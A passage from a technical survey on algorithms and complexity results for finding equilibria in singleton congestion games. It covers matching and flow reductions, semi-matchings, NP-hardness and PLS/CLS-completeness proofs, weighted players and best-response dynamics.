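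The formula relies on all players ranking the slots the same way. For two resources a and b, *Nonsymmetric singleton congestion games* (Sbabou, Smaoui and Ziad, 2011) gives an alternative that lets each player have her own costs. A player's tolerance is the largest load on a, including herself, at which she would not prefer to move to b. A player who can use only a has tolerance n, and one who can use only b has tolerance 0. If no player is ever indifferent, the equilibrium load on a is the largest number p such that at least p players have tolerance p or more.

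Their example has eight players with tolerances 5, 5, 6, 8, 5, 7, 2 and 5. Seven of them tolerate a load of 5, but only three tolerate a load of 6, so five players use a. The three with tolerances above 5 must be among them, and the player with tolerance 2 must use b. Any two of the remaining four can fill the other two places on a, which gives six equilibria. Sbabou and colleagues leave the case of three or more resources open.

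### The threshold test with personal lists

In a restricted game, the sum of the capacities is not enough to show whether the players fit, because some players may not be allowed to use the free places. The threshold test becomes a maximum flow problem. The network has a link of capacity 1 from a source to each player, a link of capacity 1 from each player to every resource on her list, and a link of capacity cap_r(t) from each resource r to a sink. Because the capacities are whole numbers, some maximum flow sends a whole number of units along every link, and each unit assigns one player to a resource. The players fit at threshold t exactly when the maximum flow is n.

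Hall's condition, a result on matchings, gives the same test without flows. For every group of players, the resources on at least one member's list must have a total capacity no smaller than the group's size.

This is clearly necessary. To show that it is also sufficient, we place as many players as possible and suppose that one is left over. We then trace the resources on her list, the players on those resources, the resources on their lists, and so on. If any resource reached this way had a free place, the players along the chain could each shift by one resource and make room for her, so all these resources are full. Their users and the leftover player together outnumber the resources' total capacity by one, and none of these players may use any other resource, so the group violates Hall's condition.

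In the running example, every resource has capacity 1 at t = 1, and the three players fit. If A lost her access to resource 1, all three players would need the two places on resources 2 and 3, and the test would fail. A binary search through the sorted cost table takes about log₂(nm) tests to find the smallest t that passes, which is the lowest maximum cost any assignment can achieve.

An assignment that passes the test may still not be an equilibrium. Suppose two players can use only X, one can use only Y, and a fourth can use Y or Z. The cost of using a resource is the number of players on it. The two players on X each have a cost of 2, so the smallest passing threshold is 2. If the fourth player uses Y, she and the other player on Y also each have a cost of 2, and the assignment passes. But she could reduce her cost to 1 by moving to Z, which is empty.

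The crowding on X sets the threshold for the whole game. But if we set aside X and its two users and repeat the test for the other players, the smallest threshold is 1, and the fourth player has to use Z.

Gairing's *Selfish Routing in Networks* (2006) describes an algorithm for identical resources that divides the game in a similar way. It was designed for weighted players but is easier to describe for players of equal weight. The algorithm picks a load level a and shifts players along chains from resources with load at least a + 2 towards resources with load at most a. If resources of both kinds remain but no chain connects them, the resources reachable from the crowded ones form a closed block, whose users have no permitted resource outside it. The algorithm then splits the game and continues in each part, with a higher level inside the block and a lower one outside. Each round of shifting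 takes O(mL) steps, where L is the total length of the players' lists.

### Matching players to slots

A more direct method uses the prices of the slots instead of the single threshold. It matches every player to a slot on a resource from her list, with at most one player per slot, and minimizes the total price. This is the assignment problem, for which many efficient algorithms exist.

A slot's price generally differs from its occupant's cost in the game. In the equilibrium (3, 1, 0) above, the players on resource 1 occupy slots priced 1, 2 and 3, but each has a cost of 3. The total price of the occupied slots is 8, while the social cost is 11.

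Some minimum-weight matching fills each resource's slots from the bottom. Suppose a matching uses the slot (r, k + 1) but leaves (r, k) empty. Moving the occupant down one slot changes the total weight by c_r(k) − c_r(k + 1), which is never positive because costs do not fall as the load grows. If the costs strictly increase, the move lowers the total weight, so a minimum-weight matching has no gaps. If some costs are equal, a minimum-weight matching may have gaps, but closing them leaves the total weight unchanged.

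After this adjustment, the players on r occupy the slots (r, 1), …, (r, n_r), so the total price of the occupied slots is the potential. Conversely, any assignment of players to resources gives a matching without gaps whose total price is the assignment's potential. A matching with the lowest total price therefore minimises the potential, so its assignment is an equilibrium.

In the running example, the potential falls below its value at the bad equilibrium A2, B3, C3 only if A and B both move. A takes slot (1, 1), and B takes slot (2, 1), which A has left. A matching algorithm evaluates both changes together, so it finds the good equilibrium.

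Milchtaich's insertion method can miss it. Suppose A arrives first and picks resource 2, and then B picks resource 3. Each has a cost of 1, so these choices are consistent with the method. When C arrives, she has to use resource 3, which raises B's cost to 2. B's cost would also be 2 if she joined A, so she stays, and the method stops at the bad equilibrium. A matching algorithm that adds players one at a time would instead make room for C with the chain of changes that adds least to the total price. Placing her in (3, 2) adds 2, while shifting B to resource 2 and A to resource 1 adds only 1.

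Bilò and colleagues use an ordinary matching algorithm for the reduction, adding (m − 1)n dummy players to fill the slots that the real players leave empty. A flow network needs no dummy players and is smaller. It keeps the links from the source to the players and from the players to the resources, each with cost 0. Separate links of capacity 1 run from each resource r to the sink, with costs c_r(1), c_r(2) and so on. A resource needs at most one of these links for each player who may use it, so the network has at most n + 2L links. A minimum-cost flow of n units uses the lower-cost links out of each resource first, for the same reason that the slots fill from the bottom.

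In *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria*, Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar (2004) showed how to find equilibria in polynomial time for a larger class of games, in which all players choose routes between the same two points of a network. Their method also reduces the problem to minimum-cost flow. They proved that finding a pure equilibrium in general congestion games is PLS-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in PLS, a large class of local search problems. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for any PLS-complete problem.

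Del Pia, Ferris and Michini (2016) reach a similar result by linear programming in *Totally Unimodular Congestion Games*. In their symmetric games, the variable for the kth slot of resource r equals 1 if at least k players use r and 0 otherwise. The linear program allows fractional values, but the structure of its constraints guarantees an optimum in whole numbers. A variant of their method covers matroid games with personal strategy sets, which include restricted singleton games. The number of arithmetic steps is polynomial and does not depend on how large the costs are.

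### Total completion time and semi-matchings

The slot matching comes from a scheduling problem of the early 1970s. If a machine processes k one-hour jobs one after another, they finish after 1, 2, …, k hours. The sum of these completion times, 1 + 2 + … + k, is the machine's share of the potential when each resource's cost equals its load, so minimising the potential is the same as minimising the total completion time. The four-player game above corresponds to three machines that take one, two and three hours per job, and both equilibria have a total completion time of 8 hours.

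In the scheduling problem, each job leaves as soon as it is finished, but in the game, players who share a resource all wait until the last one is finished. The matching therefore minimises the potential but not, in general, the social cost.

Horn (1973) and Bruno, Coffman and Sethi (1974) solved a more general problem, in which the processing time depends on both the job and the machine. If a job is i-th from last in a machine's queue, its processing time there counts toward its own completion time and those of the i − 1 jobs behind it, so it adds i times that processing time to the total. With these products as weights, the best schedule is again a minimum-weight matching of jobs to positions. *Faster Algorithms for Semi-Matching Problems* (Fakcharoenphol, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai, 2010) recounts this history and gives the running time of both algorithms as O(n³).

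Harvey, Ladner and colleagues (2005), in *Semi-Matchings for Bipartite Graphs and Load Balancing*, returned to the case of unit jobs with personal lists. They call an assignment a semi-matching because each job has exactly one machine but a machine may have many jobs. An optimal semi-matching has the lowest total completion time. One of their applications was Microsoft's Active Directory, in which each branch-office server must exchange data with a central server that stores the same part of the database.

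Harvey and colleagues' main theorem is that a semi-matching is optimal if and only if no chain of moves reduces the total completion time. A chain moves a player from one resource to a second, a player from the second to a third, and so on, so the first resource loses a player, the last gains one, and the loads in between stay the same. It reduces the total completion time exactly when the load on the first resource exceeds the load on the last by at least 2. When each resource's cost equals its load, an equilibrium only requires that no single move does so. The bad equilibrium of the running example has an improving chain of two moves, from resource 3 through resource 2 to the empty resource 1.

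According to *Efficient Load-Balancing through Distributed Token Dropping* (2020), every equilibrium (a stable assignment of customers to servers) costs at most twice as much as an optimal semi-matching by this measure. In the running example, the equilibrium costs 4 in total and the optimum costs 3.

If all resources have the same cost function, the optimal semi-matching does not depend on that function. Harvey and colleagues show that it minimises the sum of f(n_r) over all resources for every convex function f. It therefore minimises the variance of the loads, the highest load and, for any non-decreasing common cost, the potential. It also leaves as few resources empty as the lists allow. These guarantees can fail when resources have different costs. In the four-player game, the loads (3, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 1) both minimise the potential, but only the second has the lowest variance and leaves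 no resource empty.

### Running times

The general matching algorithm of Bilò and colleagues treats the nm slots as separate points and takes O(n³m³) steps. Faster methods use the way the slots are stacked.

Milchtaich's insertion takes O(nL) steps when costs are common to all players. After each arrival, a player needs to check her list only once, because until she moves she faces the same comparison each time her resource becomes fuller. The first algorithm of Harvey and colleagues has the same bound when resources share a cost function, but it ends in an optimal semi-matching. It adds players one at a time, each time searching for the least loaded resource that a chain of shifts can reach. Their second algorithm starts from a quick initial assignment and removes improving chains until none remain. It has a weaker guarantee but ran much faster in their experiments.

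Fakcharoenphol and colleagues remove many chains at once. Their algorithm divides the slot costs into a lower half and a higher half and shifts players until no chain leads from a higher-cost slot to a lower-cost one. It then splits the network into the part reachable from the higher-cost slots and the rest, and repeats this in each part. This takes O(L√n log n) steps when each resource's cost equals its load. They extend the algorithm to machines with different convex cost functions, which covers every restricted game with non-decreasing costs, and it then takes O(L√n log L) steps.

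*A generalization of Hopcroft-Karp algorithm for semi-matchings and covers in bipartite graphs* (2011) matches the first of these bounds with a different method. It also describes an algorithm based on fast matrix multiplication, whose running time grows roughly as the total number of players and resources raised to the power 2.38. This is an improvement when the lists are long.

The table compares the main bounds for 1,000 players and 1,000 resources. In the restricted games, each player may choose from 100 resources, so L = 100,000. The figures ignore constant factors.

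| Game | Method | Bound | Approximate number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Players choose in turn | nm | 10^6 |
| Restricted | General matching with all slots | n³m³ | 10^18 |
| Restricted | Milchtaich's insertion | nL | 10^8 |
| Restricted | Removing many chains at once | L√n log L | 5 × 10^7 |

Recent flow algorithms have even better bounds. *Maximum Flow and Minimum-Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time* (Chen, Kyng and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that finds a minimum-cost flow in E^(1+o(1)) steps on a network with E links, where o(1) shrinks towards 0 as the network grows. The slot network has at most n + 2L links, so once the slot prices are available, this algorithm finds an equilibrium in L^(1+o(1)) steps, which is close to the time needed to read the players' lists.

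Their theorem requires whole-number costs that are not too large. To find an equilibrium for other costs, one can replace each cost with its rank in the sorted cost table. The ranks are whole numbers no greater than nm. The equilibria stay the same, even with personal lists, because whether a player wants to move depends only on which of two costs is lower. However, the flow then minimises the potential computed from the ranks, and a different equilibrium may minimise the original potential.

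For games of realistic size, the almost-linear bound is mainly of theoretical interest. Kyng, Meierhans and colleagues (2026), in *A Simpler and Faster Min-Cost Flow Solver via Min-Ratio Cycles*, give an explicit bound of E times

e^(O(log^(20/21) E · log log E)).

If the constant hidden in the O is 1, this factor exceeds 10^23 for a network with a billion links. For a game of that size, the factor √n log L in the older bound is below a million. These are worst-case bounds, so an actual program may run much faster. The new algorithm can also keep track of whether a flow below a given cost exists as links are added. In a game, it could detect when longer lists first allow the potential to fall to a chosen level.

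Both of these algorithms rely on methods from continuous optimisation. *Combinatorial Minimum Cost Flow in Almost-Linear Time on Dense Graphs* (Haeupler, Jiang and Saranurak, 2026) instead gives a randomised algorithm that reroutes flow along paths, much as the semi-matching algorithms shift chains of players. It takes V^(2+o(1)) steps on a network with V points. When all resources have the same cost function, the network of Harvey and colleagues has at most 2n + m + 2 points, so the bound becomes (n + m)^(2+o(1)). This is nearly optimal if n and m are similar and most players may use most resources, because the lists alone then have about n² entries.

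### Where falling costs break the argument

The matching argument uses the assumption on costs only when it moves a player down into an empty slot. If the lower slot has a higher cost, this move can raise the total cost, so a minimum-cost matching may use the second slot on a resource without using the first.

Suppose three players choose among three resources. Player A may use 1 or 2, B may use 2 or 3, and C may use 3 or 1. Each resource has a cost of 1 if it has one user and 0 if it has more. The matching can put A in slot (1, 2), B in (2, 2) and C in (3, 2), for a total cost of 0. In the game, however, each player is alone on her resource and has a cost of 1. This isn't an equilibrium, because A could reduce her cost to 0 by joining B on resource 2.

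The threshold test fails for the same reason. A resource can now cost more than t at loads below the largest load at which it costs at most t.

With costs like these, the potential equals the number of resources in use. If the resources are the points of a graph and each player is a line that must choose one of its two endpoints, minimising the potential means finding the smallest set of points that includes an endpoint of every line. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. Bilò and colleagues use it to prove that minimising the potential is NP-hard when costs fall with the load, even if all resources have the same cost function and each player has only two choices. If every player may use every resource, the problem is easy, because some assignment with the lowest potential puts all players on one resource. Trying each resource in turn is therefore enough.

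The hardness result applies only to finding the lowest potential. Bilò and colleagues note that every sequence of improving moves in a singleton game has polynomial length, so players making such moves still reach some equilibrium quickly when costs fall.

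## Questions that are harder than finding one equilibrium

An algorithm that finds one equilibrium may miss another with a lower total cost. In the four-player game above, both equilibria minimise the potential, but the total cost is 11 in one and 9 in the other. Listing all equilibria to find the one with the lowest total cost takes too long in general. With 100 players and 50 resources, the earlier game in which resources have zero cost only at even loads has about 5 × 10^28 equilibrium load patterns.

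### The cheapest equilibrium of a symmetric game

For symmetric games with arbitrary costs, Ieong and colleagues find an equilibrium with the lowest social cost without listing every equilibrium. They use a dynamic programme, which solves the problem for a few resources first and reuses those answers for larger sets.

If we delete some resources from an equilibrium, along with the players on them, the rest is still an equilibrium. But combining two partial equilibria may not give an equilibrium, because a player in one part may prefer a resource in the other. We can check this by finding, for each part, the highest cost that any player in it has and the lowest cost that a newcomer would have there. The combination is an equilibrium if and only if neither part's highest cost exceeds the other's lowest cost for a newcomer.

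In the four-player game, where the resources cost x, 2x and 3x at load x, suppose two players are on resource 1, one is on resource 2 and one is on resource 3. Across resources 1 and 2, the highest cost is 2, and a newcomer's cost would be at least 3. On resource 3, the player's cost is 3, and a newcomer's would be 6. Since 2 ≤ 6 and 3 ≤ 3, these two parts together form an equilibrium. Of the game's two equilibria, this one has the lower total cost.

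The programme adds the resources one at a time. At each stage, it stores the lowest social cost for each combination of the number of players placed so far, an upper bound on the highest cost any of them incurs, and a lower bound on the lowest cost a player would incur by joining one of the resources. Each bound takes one of at most nm values from the cost table, so there are about n³m³ entries to fill. For each entry, the programme compares up to n³m² combinations of a load for the new resource and the two bounds for the earlier ones, which gives O(n⁶m⁵) steps in total. To minimise the highest cost instead of the social cost, it takes the larger of the values for the new resource and the earlier ones instead of adding them.

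For 20 players and 10 resources, this bound is about 6 × 10^12. It falls considerably if we first fix which resource has the highest cost and how many players use it. For every other resource, we can then easily list the loads compatible with this choice, and any combination of listed loads that sums to the number of players is an equilibrium. The programme only has to track the number of players placed, so it takes O(n³m²) steps, or about 800,000 in this example.

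### The cheapest equilibrium above a given cost

The problem becomes NP-hard if we ask for the equilibrium with the lowest social cost among those whose social cost is at least some amount B. Ieong and colleagues prove this by a reduction from PARTITION, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with the same sum.

One such reduction turns a list of q numbers with sum 2S into a game with 2q players. Each number a gets its own resource, which costs each user a/2 when two players use it. There are also q spare resources, which cost nothing when two players use them. On every resource, any load other than 2 costs each user more than 2S.

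If every resource has a load of 0 or 2, nobody wants to move, because a player who moved would create a load of 1 or 3. Pairs of players can therefore occupy any selection of the numbered resources, with the remaining pairs on spare resources, and the social cost is the sum of the selected numbers. In any other equilibrium, some player has a cost above 2S. So among equilibria with a social cost of at least S, the lowest social cost is exactly S if the list can be split into two parts with equal sums, and more than S if it cannot.

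For the list 1, 2, 5, half the sum is 4. The selections cost 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 8, so the cheapest equilibrium with a cost of at least 4 has cost 5, which means the list has no even split. Without the lower limit, the problem would be trivial because the players could all use spare resources at no cost.

Ieong and colleagues motivate the problem with a contractor who has a budget of B and whose coders choose their own projects. But a budget is normally an upper limit, and the cheapest equilibrium within an upper limit is the cheapest one overall. The problem becomes hard again if the contractor wants to spend as much of the budget as possible, because PARTITION then reduces to it through the same game. Both versions are hard only when the costs are large numbers. If the costs are small whole numbers, the dynamic programme can also track the exact social cost.

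### The cheapest equilibrium with personal lists

Ieong and colleagues left open how hard it is to find the equilibrium with the lowest social cost when each player has her own list of allowed resources. A construction in *The Complexity of Welfare Maximization in Congestion Games* (Meyers and Schulz, 2008) leads to an answer. It starts from the minimum cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets in a given collection that together contain every element. Each element becomes a player and each set a resource, which a player may use if the set contains her element. A resource with k users costs each of them 1/k, so their costs add up to 1. The social cost is therefore the number of sets in use, and minimising it is NP-hard.

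Finding the lowest-cost equilibrium of this game is just as hard. If the players start from a smallest cover and make improving moves, no player moves to an empty resource, because her cost there would be 1, the highest in the game. The moves therefore end in an equilibrium that uses no more resources than the smallest cover has sets.

The costs in this game fall with the load, but a variant has non-decreasing costs. Each resource gets one extra player who can use only that resource. A resource costs 0 for a lone user and 1 per user when it is shared. An element's player therefore pays 1 whichever resource she chooses, so every assignment is an equilibrium. The extra player on a resource pays 1 only if somebody joins her. The social cost is then the number of elements plus the number of sets in use, so the sets used in a cheapest equilibrium again form a smallest cover.

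Finding the lowest-cost equilibrium is NP-hard even in restricted games with non-decreasing costs, where finding one equilibrium is easy. Minimising the potential does not help, because every assignment in this variant has the same potential.

### The lowest potential and the lowest social cost

A planner who can assign players to resources can minimise social cost directly, without needing an equilibrium. In a symmetric singleton game, a dynamic programme that tracks only the number of players placed finds the minimum in O(n²m) steps, for any costs. The cover games above show that the problem is NP-hard with personal lists, but there is an important exception.

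The k-th user of a resource raises the total cost there by

k · c_r(k) − (k − 1) · c_r(k − 1).

If we use this increase as the cost of slot (r, k), the costs of the first k slots on r add up to k · c_r(k), the total cost to k users. When the increases never get smaller as the load grows, the total cost is convex, and the slot matching of the previous section finds the lowest social cost. Meyers and Schulz use the same slot costs to find the lowest social cost in networks where all players start from one point. Del Pia and colleagues have a polynomial-time algorithm for matroid games, which include restricted singleton games, when total costs are convex. In the cover game with non-decreasing costs, the increases are 0, 2, 1, 1 and so on, so the total cost is not convex.

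For the translation in the other direction, Bilò and colleagues replace each cost c_r(k) with the average of c_r(1), …, c_r(k). The social cost of the new game equals the potential of the old one, so methods for minimising the social cost can also be used to minimise the potential.

Bilò and colleagues then ask how large strategies can be before minimising the potential becomes hard. If costs are non-decreasing and each strategy contains two resources, a matching still finds the minimum in symmetric games. Each player corresponds to a line that joins a slot on one resource to a slot on another, and the matching selects n lines with the lowest total weight so that no two share a slot. It doesn't matter which player gets which line, because all players have the same strategies. Finding the matching takes O(n³m³) steps. With personal strategies, the lines are no longer interchangeable, and the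 problem is NP-hard even for linear costs. With three resources per strategy, it is NP-hard even in symmetric games.

The table summarises these results. "Rising" includes constant costs, and so does "falling".

| Resources per strategy | Players' options | Costs | One equilibrium | Lowest potential | Lowest social cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | symmetric | rising | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
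| 1 | personal | rising | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard, but polynomial for convex total costs |
| 1 | symmetric | falling | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| 1 | personal | falling | polynomial | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| up to 2 | symmetric | rising | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial for convex total costs |
| up to 2 | personal | rising | open | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| up to 3 | symmetric | rising | open | NP-hard | NP-hard |

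An equilibrium only has to be a local minimum of the potential, so it can be much easier to find than the global minimum, as it is with personal lists and falling costs. Bilò and colleagues list the two cases marked "open" as questions for future work.

For the social cost, the last row follows from a proof by Meyers and Schulz. Their game has three groups of resources, and each strategy takes one resource from each group. A resource with k users costs each of them k − 1. The minimum social cost is therefore 0 exactly when the players can choose strategies that do not overlap, and deciding whether they can is the NP-complete problem of three-dimensional matching. An algorithm that guarantees a cost within a fixed factor of the optimum must reach 0 whenever the optimum is 0, so no such algorithm runs in polynomial time unless P = NP.

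Bilò and colleagues adapt an algorithm by Paccagnan and Gairing to approximate the minimum potential and the minimum social cost in games with arbitrary strategies, provided the costs are polynomials with no negative coefficients and a positive value at load 1. With linear costs, the adapted algorithm gets arbitrarily close to a factor of 1.5 for the potential and 2 for the social cost. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor for either unless P = NP.

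These factors come from comparing a resource that has exactly one user with a resource whose load follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1. If c_r(k) = k, a resource with load k contributes k(k + 1)/2 to the potential and k² to the social cost. At load 1, both equal 1. Under the Poisson distribution, k has expectation 1 and k² has expectation 2, so the expected contributions are 1.5 and 2. For cubic costs, the factors are 6.75 and 15.

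For singleton games with falling costs, Bilò and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a state whose potential is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n times the minimum. This factor is the best possible unless P = NP.

### Players with different weights

When all players may use every resource, one method finds an equilibrium for weighted players. The players enter in order of decreasing weight, and each chooses the resource where her cost is lowest at that point. The method works for identical resources and for related ones, whose cost is the load divided by a speed. Gairing describes it as Graham's scheduling rule, which puts the largest job first, and credits Fotakis and colleagues with noticing that it produces an equilibrium.

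To see why, suppose a newcomer of weight w joins resource r. Anyone already there has a weight of at least w. If she moved to another resource s, she would add at least as much load to s as the newcomer would have, and the newcomer found s no better than r, so she has no reason to move. Players on other resources have the same costs as before, and r has become no more attractive to them. This argument works whenever all players share the same cost functions and these never fall as the load grows.

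The order in which players enter can determine whether the result is an equilibrium. Suppose there are two identical resources and players of weights 1, 1 and 2. If the light players enter first, they take one resource each. The heavy player then joins one of them, making the loads 3 and 1, and the light player on the fuller resource wants to leave. If the heavy player enters first, the loads are 2 and 2, which is an equilibrium.

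Finding the equilibrium with the lowest maximum cost is harder. On two identical resources, an assignment with equal loads is always an equilibrium and has the lowest possible maximum cost, so finding the best equilibrium would show whether such an assignment exists, which is the PARTITION problem again. Gairing therefore approximates the best equilibrium in two steps. First, a scheduling algorithm by Hochbaum and Shmoys produces an assignment whose maximum cost is at most 1 + ε times the minimum, for any chosen ε > 0. Then each player, in order of decreasing weight, gets one turn to move to the best resource for them. On identical resources, such a move never gives a player of equal or greater weight a reason to move, so the assignment is an equilibrium after one round, and its maximum cost has not risen.

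This repair step needs at most n moves, but finding the fewest moves is hard. Gairing proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether k improving moves can turn a given assignment into an equilibrium, even on two identical resources. The proof takes a PARTITION problem with k numbers and creates one heavy player for each number, plus 4k light players with a total weight of 1. All the heavy players start on the same resource. With only k moves, the light players can't make up for an uneven split of the heavy ones, so the heavy players must split evenly to reach an equilibrium.

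With personal lists, the argument for the largest-first rule fails, since the newcomer may have avoided s only because she was not allowed to use it. Gairing and colleagues' algorithm from the previous section, which shifts players along chains and splits the game, finds an equilibrium in polynomial time when resources are identical and weights are whole numbers. It satisfies players in order of decreasing weight.

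After the stage for weight w, the resources form blocks. In each block, all loads lie between some level a and a + w, and the block's players of weight w or less have no permitted resource in a block with a lower level. A player of weight w therefore has a cost of at most a + w, and her cost would be at least a + w on any other resource she may use. For the next weight, the algorithm narrows these ranges by further shifts and splits. This never lowers a lower limit or raises an upper one, so the heavier players still cannot gain by moving.

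In 2006, Gairing wrote that it was not known whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for finding an equilibrium when weighted players have personal lists and resources have different speeds. The ordering proof shows that an equilibrium exists, but it does not give a polynomial bound on the number of moves needed to reach one. If all players have the same weight, Milchtaich's insertion method finds an equilibrium in polynomial time.

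### Larger strategies

Fabrikant and colleagues proved that when players choose arbitrary sets of resources, finding even one equilibrium is complete for the class PLS (polynomial local search). A problem in this class has polynomial-time procedures that produce a first solution, compute the value of any solution, and either find a better neighbouring solution or confirm that there is none. The task is to find a solution with no better neighbour. Repeated improvement always leads to one, but it may take exponentially many steps.

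Congestion games fit this description, with assignments as solutions, the potential as their value and single players' moves as the links between neighbours.

A graph problem shows why congestion games are this hard. Suppose we divide the vertices of a graph with weighted edges into two sides. The division is locally optimal if moving a single vertex to the other side never increases the total weight of the edges between the sides. Schäffer and Yannakakis proved in 1991 that finding a locally optimal division is PLS-complete.

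This becomes a game in which each point is a player and each line has two resources, one for each side. A resource has cost zero for a single user, and its cost to each of two users is the weight of the line. A player who picks a side uses that side's resource on each of her lines, so her cost is the total weight of the lines that connect her to players on her own side. Switching sides lowers her cost exactly when it increases the total weight of the lines that cross between the sides, so the equilibria are the locally optimal divisions.

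In general, finding an approximate equilibrium is as hard as finding an exact one. In an approximate equilibrium, no player can reduce their cost by a factor of α or more. Skopalik and Vöcking show in *Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* that finding one is PLS-complete for every α computable in polynomial time. This result depends on unrestricted costs. For linear costs, Feldotto, Leder and Skopalik (2018), in *Congestion Games with Complementarities*, cite a polynomial-time algorithm by Caragiannis and colleagues that achieves any factor above 2.

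When players can use several resources at once, weights make equilibria even harder to find. *Node Max-Cut and Computing Equilibria in Linear Weighted Congestion Games* (2019) proves that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete for weighted players in two cases that are easy when all weights are equal. In the first, every resource's cost equals its load. In the second, costs are linear and all players travel between the same two points of a network built by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side.

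### Why matroids stay easy

Some games whose strategies contain several resources are as easy as singleton games. Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking prove in *On the Impact of Combinatorial Structure on Congestion Games* (2006) that best responses lead to an equilibrium in polynomially many moves if each player's strategies are the bases of a matroid. For example, a player might choose any three resources from her list, or a set of links that connects all the points of a network without forming a loop.

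If a player in a matroid game can improve by switching to another base, she can also improve by exchanging one resource for another. She can therefore reach a best response through single exchanges, none of which raises her cost, and each exchange is like a move in a singleton game. Takazawa uses these exchanges to extend his results on priorities from singleton games to matroid games.

Each exchange compares only two costs, so only their order matters. We can then replace every cost by its rank in the sorted cost table, as in the singleton case. The potential becomes a whole number of moderate size that falls with every best response. *Distributed control and game design* (2019) thus bounds the number of best responses by n²m times the number of resources in the largest base.

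This fails for a player who can choose either resource 1 alone or resources 2 and 3 together. These sets differ in size, whereas all bases of a matroid have the same size. Suppose resource 1 costs 5. If the other two cost 1 and 2, she prefers the pair, but if they cost 3 and 4, she prefers resource 1. The order of the three costs is the same in both cases, so ranks alone do not determine her choice.

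Ackermann, Röglin and Vöcking also prove that the structure of each player's strategies guarantees polynomially many moves only if it has the matroid property. Feldotto and colleagues note that this holds for non-decreasing costs. The result concerns how quickly players reach an equilibrium by themselves, but an algorithm may find one in another way. For example, routes between two fixed points of a network generally do not form a matroid, yet computing a minimum-cost flow finds an equilibrium when all players travel between the same two points and costs are non-decreasing.

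The flow method can also select among equilibria. An equilibrium is perfect if it is a limit of equilibria in games where each player picks every strategy by mistake with some small probability, as these probabilities shrink to zero. The bad equilibrium A2, B3, C3 of the running example is not perfect, because if B occasionally picks resource 2 by mistake, A's expected cost there exceeds 1 and she strictly prefers resource 1. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) shows how to find a perfect equilibrium in polynomial time in symmetric network games and symmetric matroid games, which include symmetric singleton games. For networks, the method builds the mistakes into the costs and solves a minimum-cost flow problem with the probability of a mistake left as a symbol.

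### Mixed equilibria in networks

When players travel between different pairs of points in a network, finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete. Finding any mixed equilibrium might be easier, since every pure equilibrium is also a mixed one. Together with a result by Fearnley and colleagues, *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2020) shows that finding a mixed equilibrium in general congestion games is complete for CLS (continuous local search), the class of problems in both PLS and PPAD. PPAD captures the difficulty of finding mixed equilibria in arbitrary games.

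Their proof did not cover networks, where each strategy must be a path. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and Yan, 2026) proves that finding a mixed equilibrium in a network is CLS-complete, even if the cost of each link is a constant times its load. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would therefore give one for every problem in CLS.

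The proof by Anagnostides and colleagues uses coordination games on graphs, in which each player chooses 0 or 1 and the two players at the ends of a line always receive the same payoff from it. The expected payoffs contain products of different players' probabilities but never the square of one player's probability. The hard problem they start from contains squares, so they represent each variable by two players and replace its square with the product of the two players' probabilities.

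This works only if the two players choose the same probability. Additional control players ensure that every equilibrium yields a solution to the original problem. If some control player randomises, the corresponding copies agree and give a solution directly. If none does, their choices encode a solution to a discrete version of the problem, which leads to a solution of the original. A final step translates the coordination game into routes through a network.

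Singleton games correspond to networks of parallel links, sometimes with limits on which links a player can use. The hardness result does not apply to them, because the algorithms of the previous section find a pure equilibrium in polynomial time.

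## How fast players reach equilibrium by themselves

The algorithms above need someone who sees the whole game and assigns every player to a resource. More often, players such as drivers or jobs move one at a time, and each player's move is based only on its own cost. The potential guarantees that this process ends, but not that it ends quickly. How long it takes depends on whether players make better responses (any moves that lower their own cost) or best responses (the moves that lower it most). The bounds below are for the worst starting assignment and order of moves, except in the simulations and random processes.

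### Counting moves with ranks

Ieong and colleagues prove that better responses reach an equilibrium in at most n²m moves. Rosenthal's potential does not show this directly, because it can be very large and fall by only a tiny amount at each move. They therefore replace every cost with its rank, as described earlier, which leaves every player's preferences unchanged. No rank exceeds nm.

The potential computed from the ranks is the sum of n ranks, one for each player. Each rank is at most nm, so the potential is at most n²m. It is a positive whole number, and each better response lowers it by at least 1.

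This argument holds even if costs don't rise with the load, and it also holds with personal lists, since they only remove possible moves. Kesselheim (2020), in *Computing Equilibria in Congestion Games*, proves the bound for restricted games and gives an example with three players and three servers. At loads 1, 2 and 3, the first server costs 20, 30 and 50; the second costs 30, 70 and 90; and the third costs 15, 16 and 17. The corresponding ranks are 4, 5 and 6 for the first server; 5, 7 and 8 for the second; and 1, 2 and 3 for the third. With ranks, the potential is at most 20, when everyone uses the second server, and at least 6, when everyone uses the third. So no sequence of better responses has more than 14 moves, whatever the players' lists, compared with 27 under the general bound.

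The argument requires each player to use only one resource at a time. Ieong and colleagues describe a single player who may use any set of m resources, which cost 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If she starts with all of them, she can lower her total cost by exactly 1 at each move, counting down in binary, and take 2^m − 1 moves to reach zero, although a best response would get her there in one move.

### Best responses and the open gap

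In symmetric games with non-decreasing costs, best responses are much faster. In *Congestion Games with Linearly Independent Paths*, Fotakis (2008) describes it as well known that they take at most n moves, and extends the result to a class of networks. The proof for single resources is short. After a player moves from r to s as a best response, her cost is no higher than it would be on any other resource, including r, so she is satisfied.

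Now take a player who was already satisfied before the move.

- If she is on s, her cost has risen to the mover's new cost, and the mover has just found nothing better.
- If she is elsewhere, the only option that has improved is r. Joining it would cost her what the mover paid there, which is more than the mover's new cost. She could have had that new cost herself by moving to s, and she preferred to stay where she was.

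Satisfied players therefore stay satisfied, and each player moves at most once. The second case fails with personal lists, since the satisfied player may have stayed only because she was not allowed to use s.

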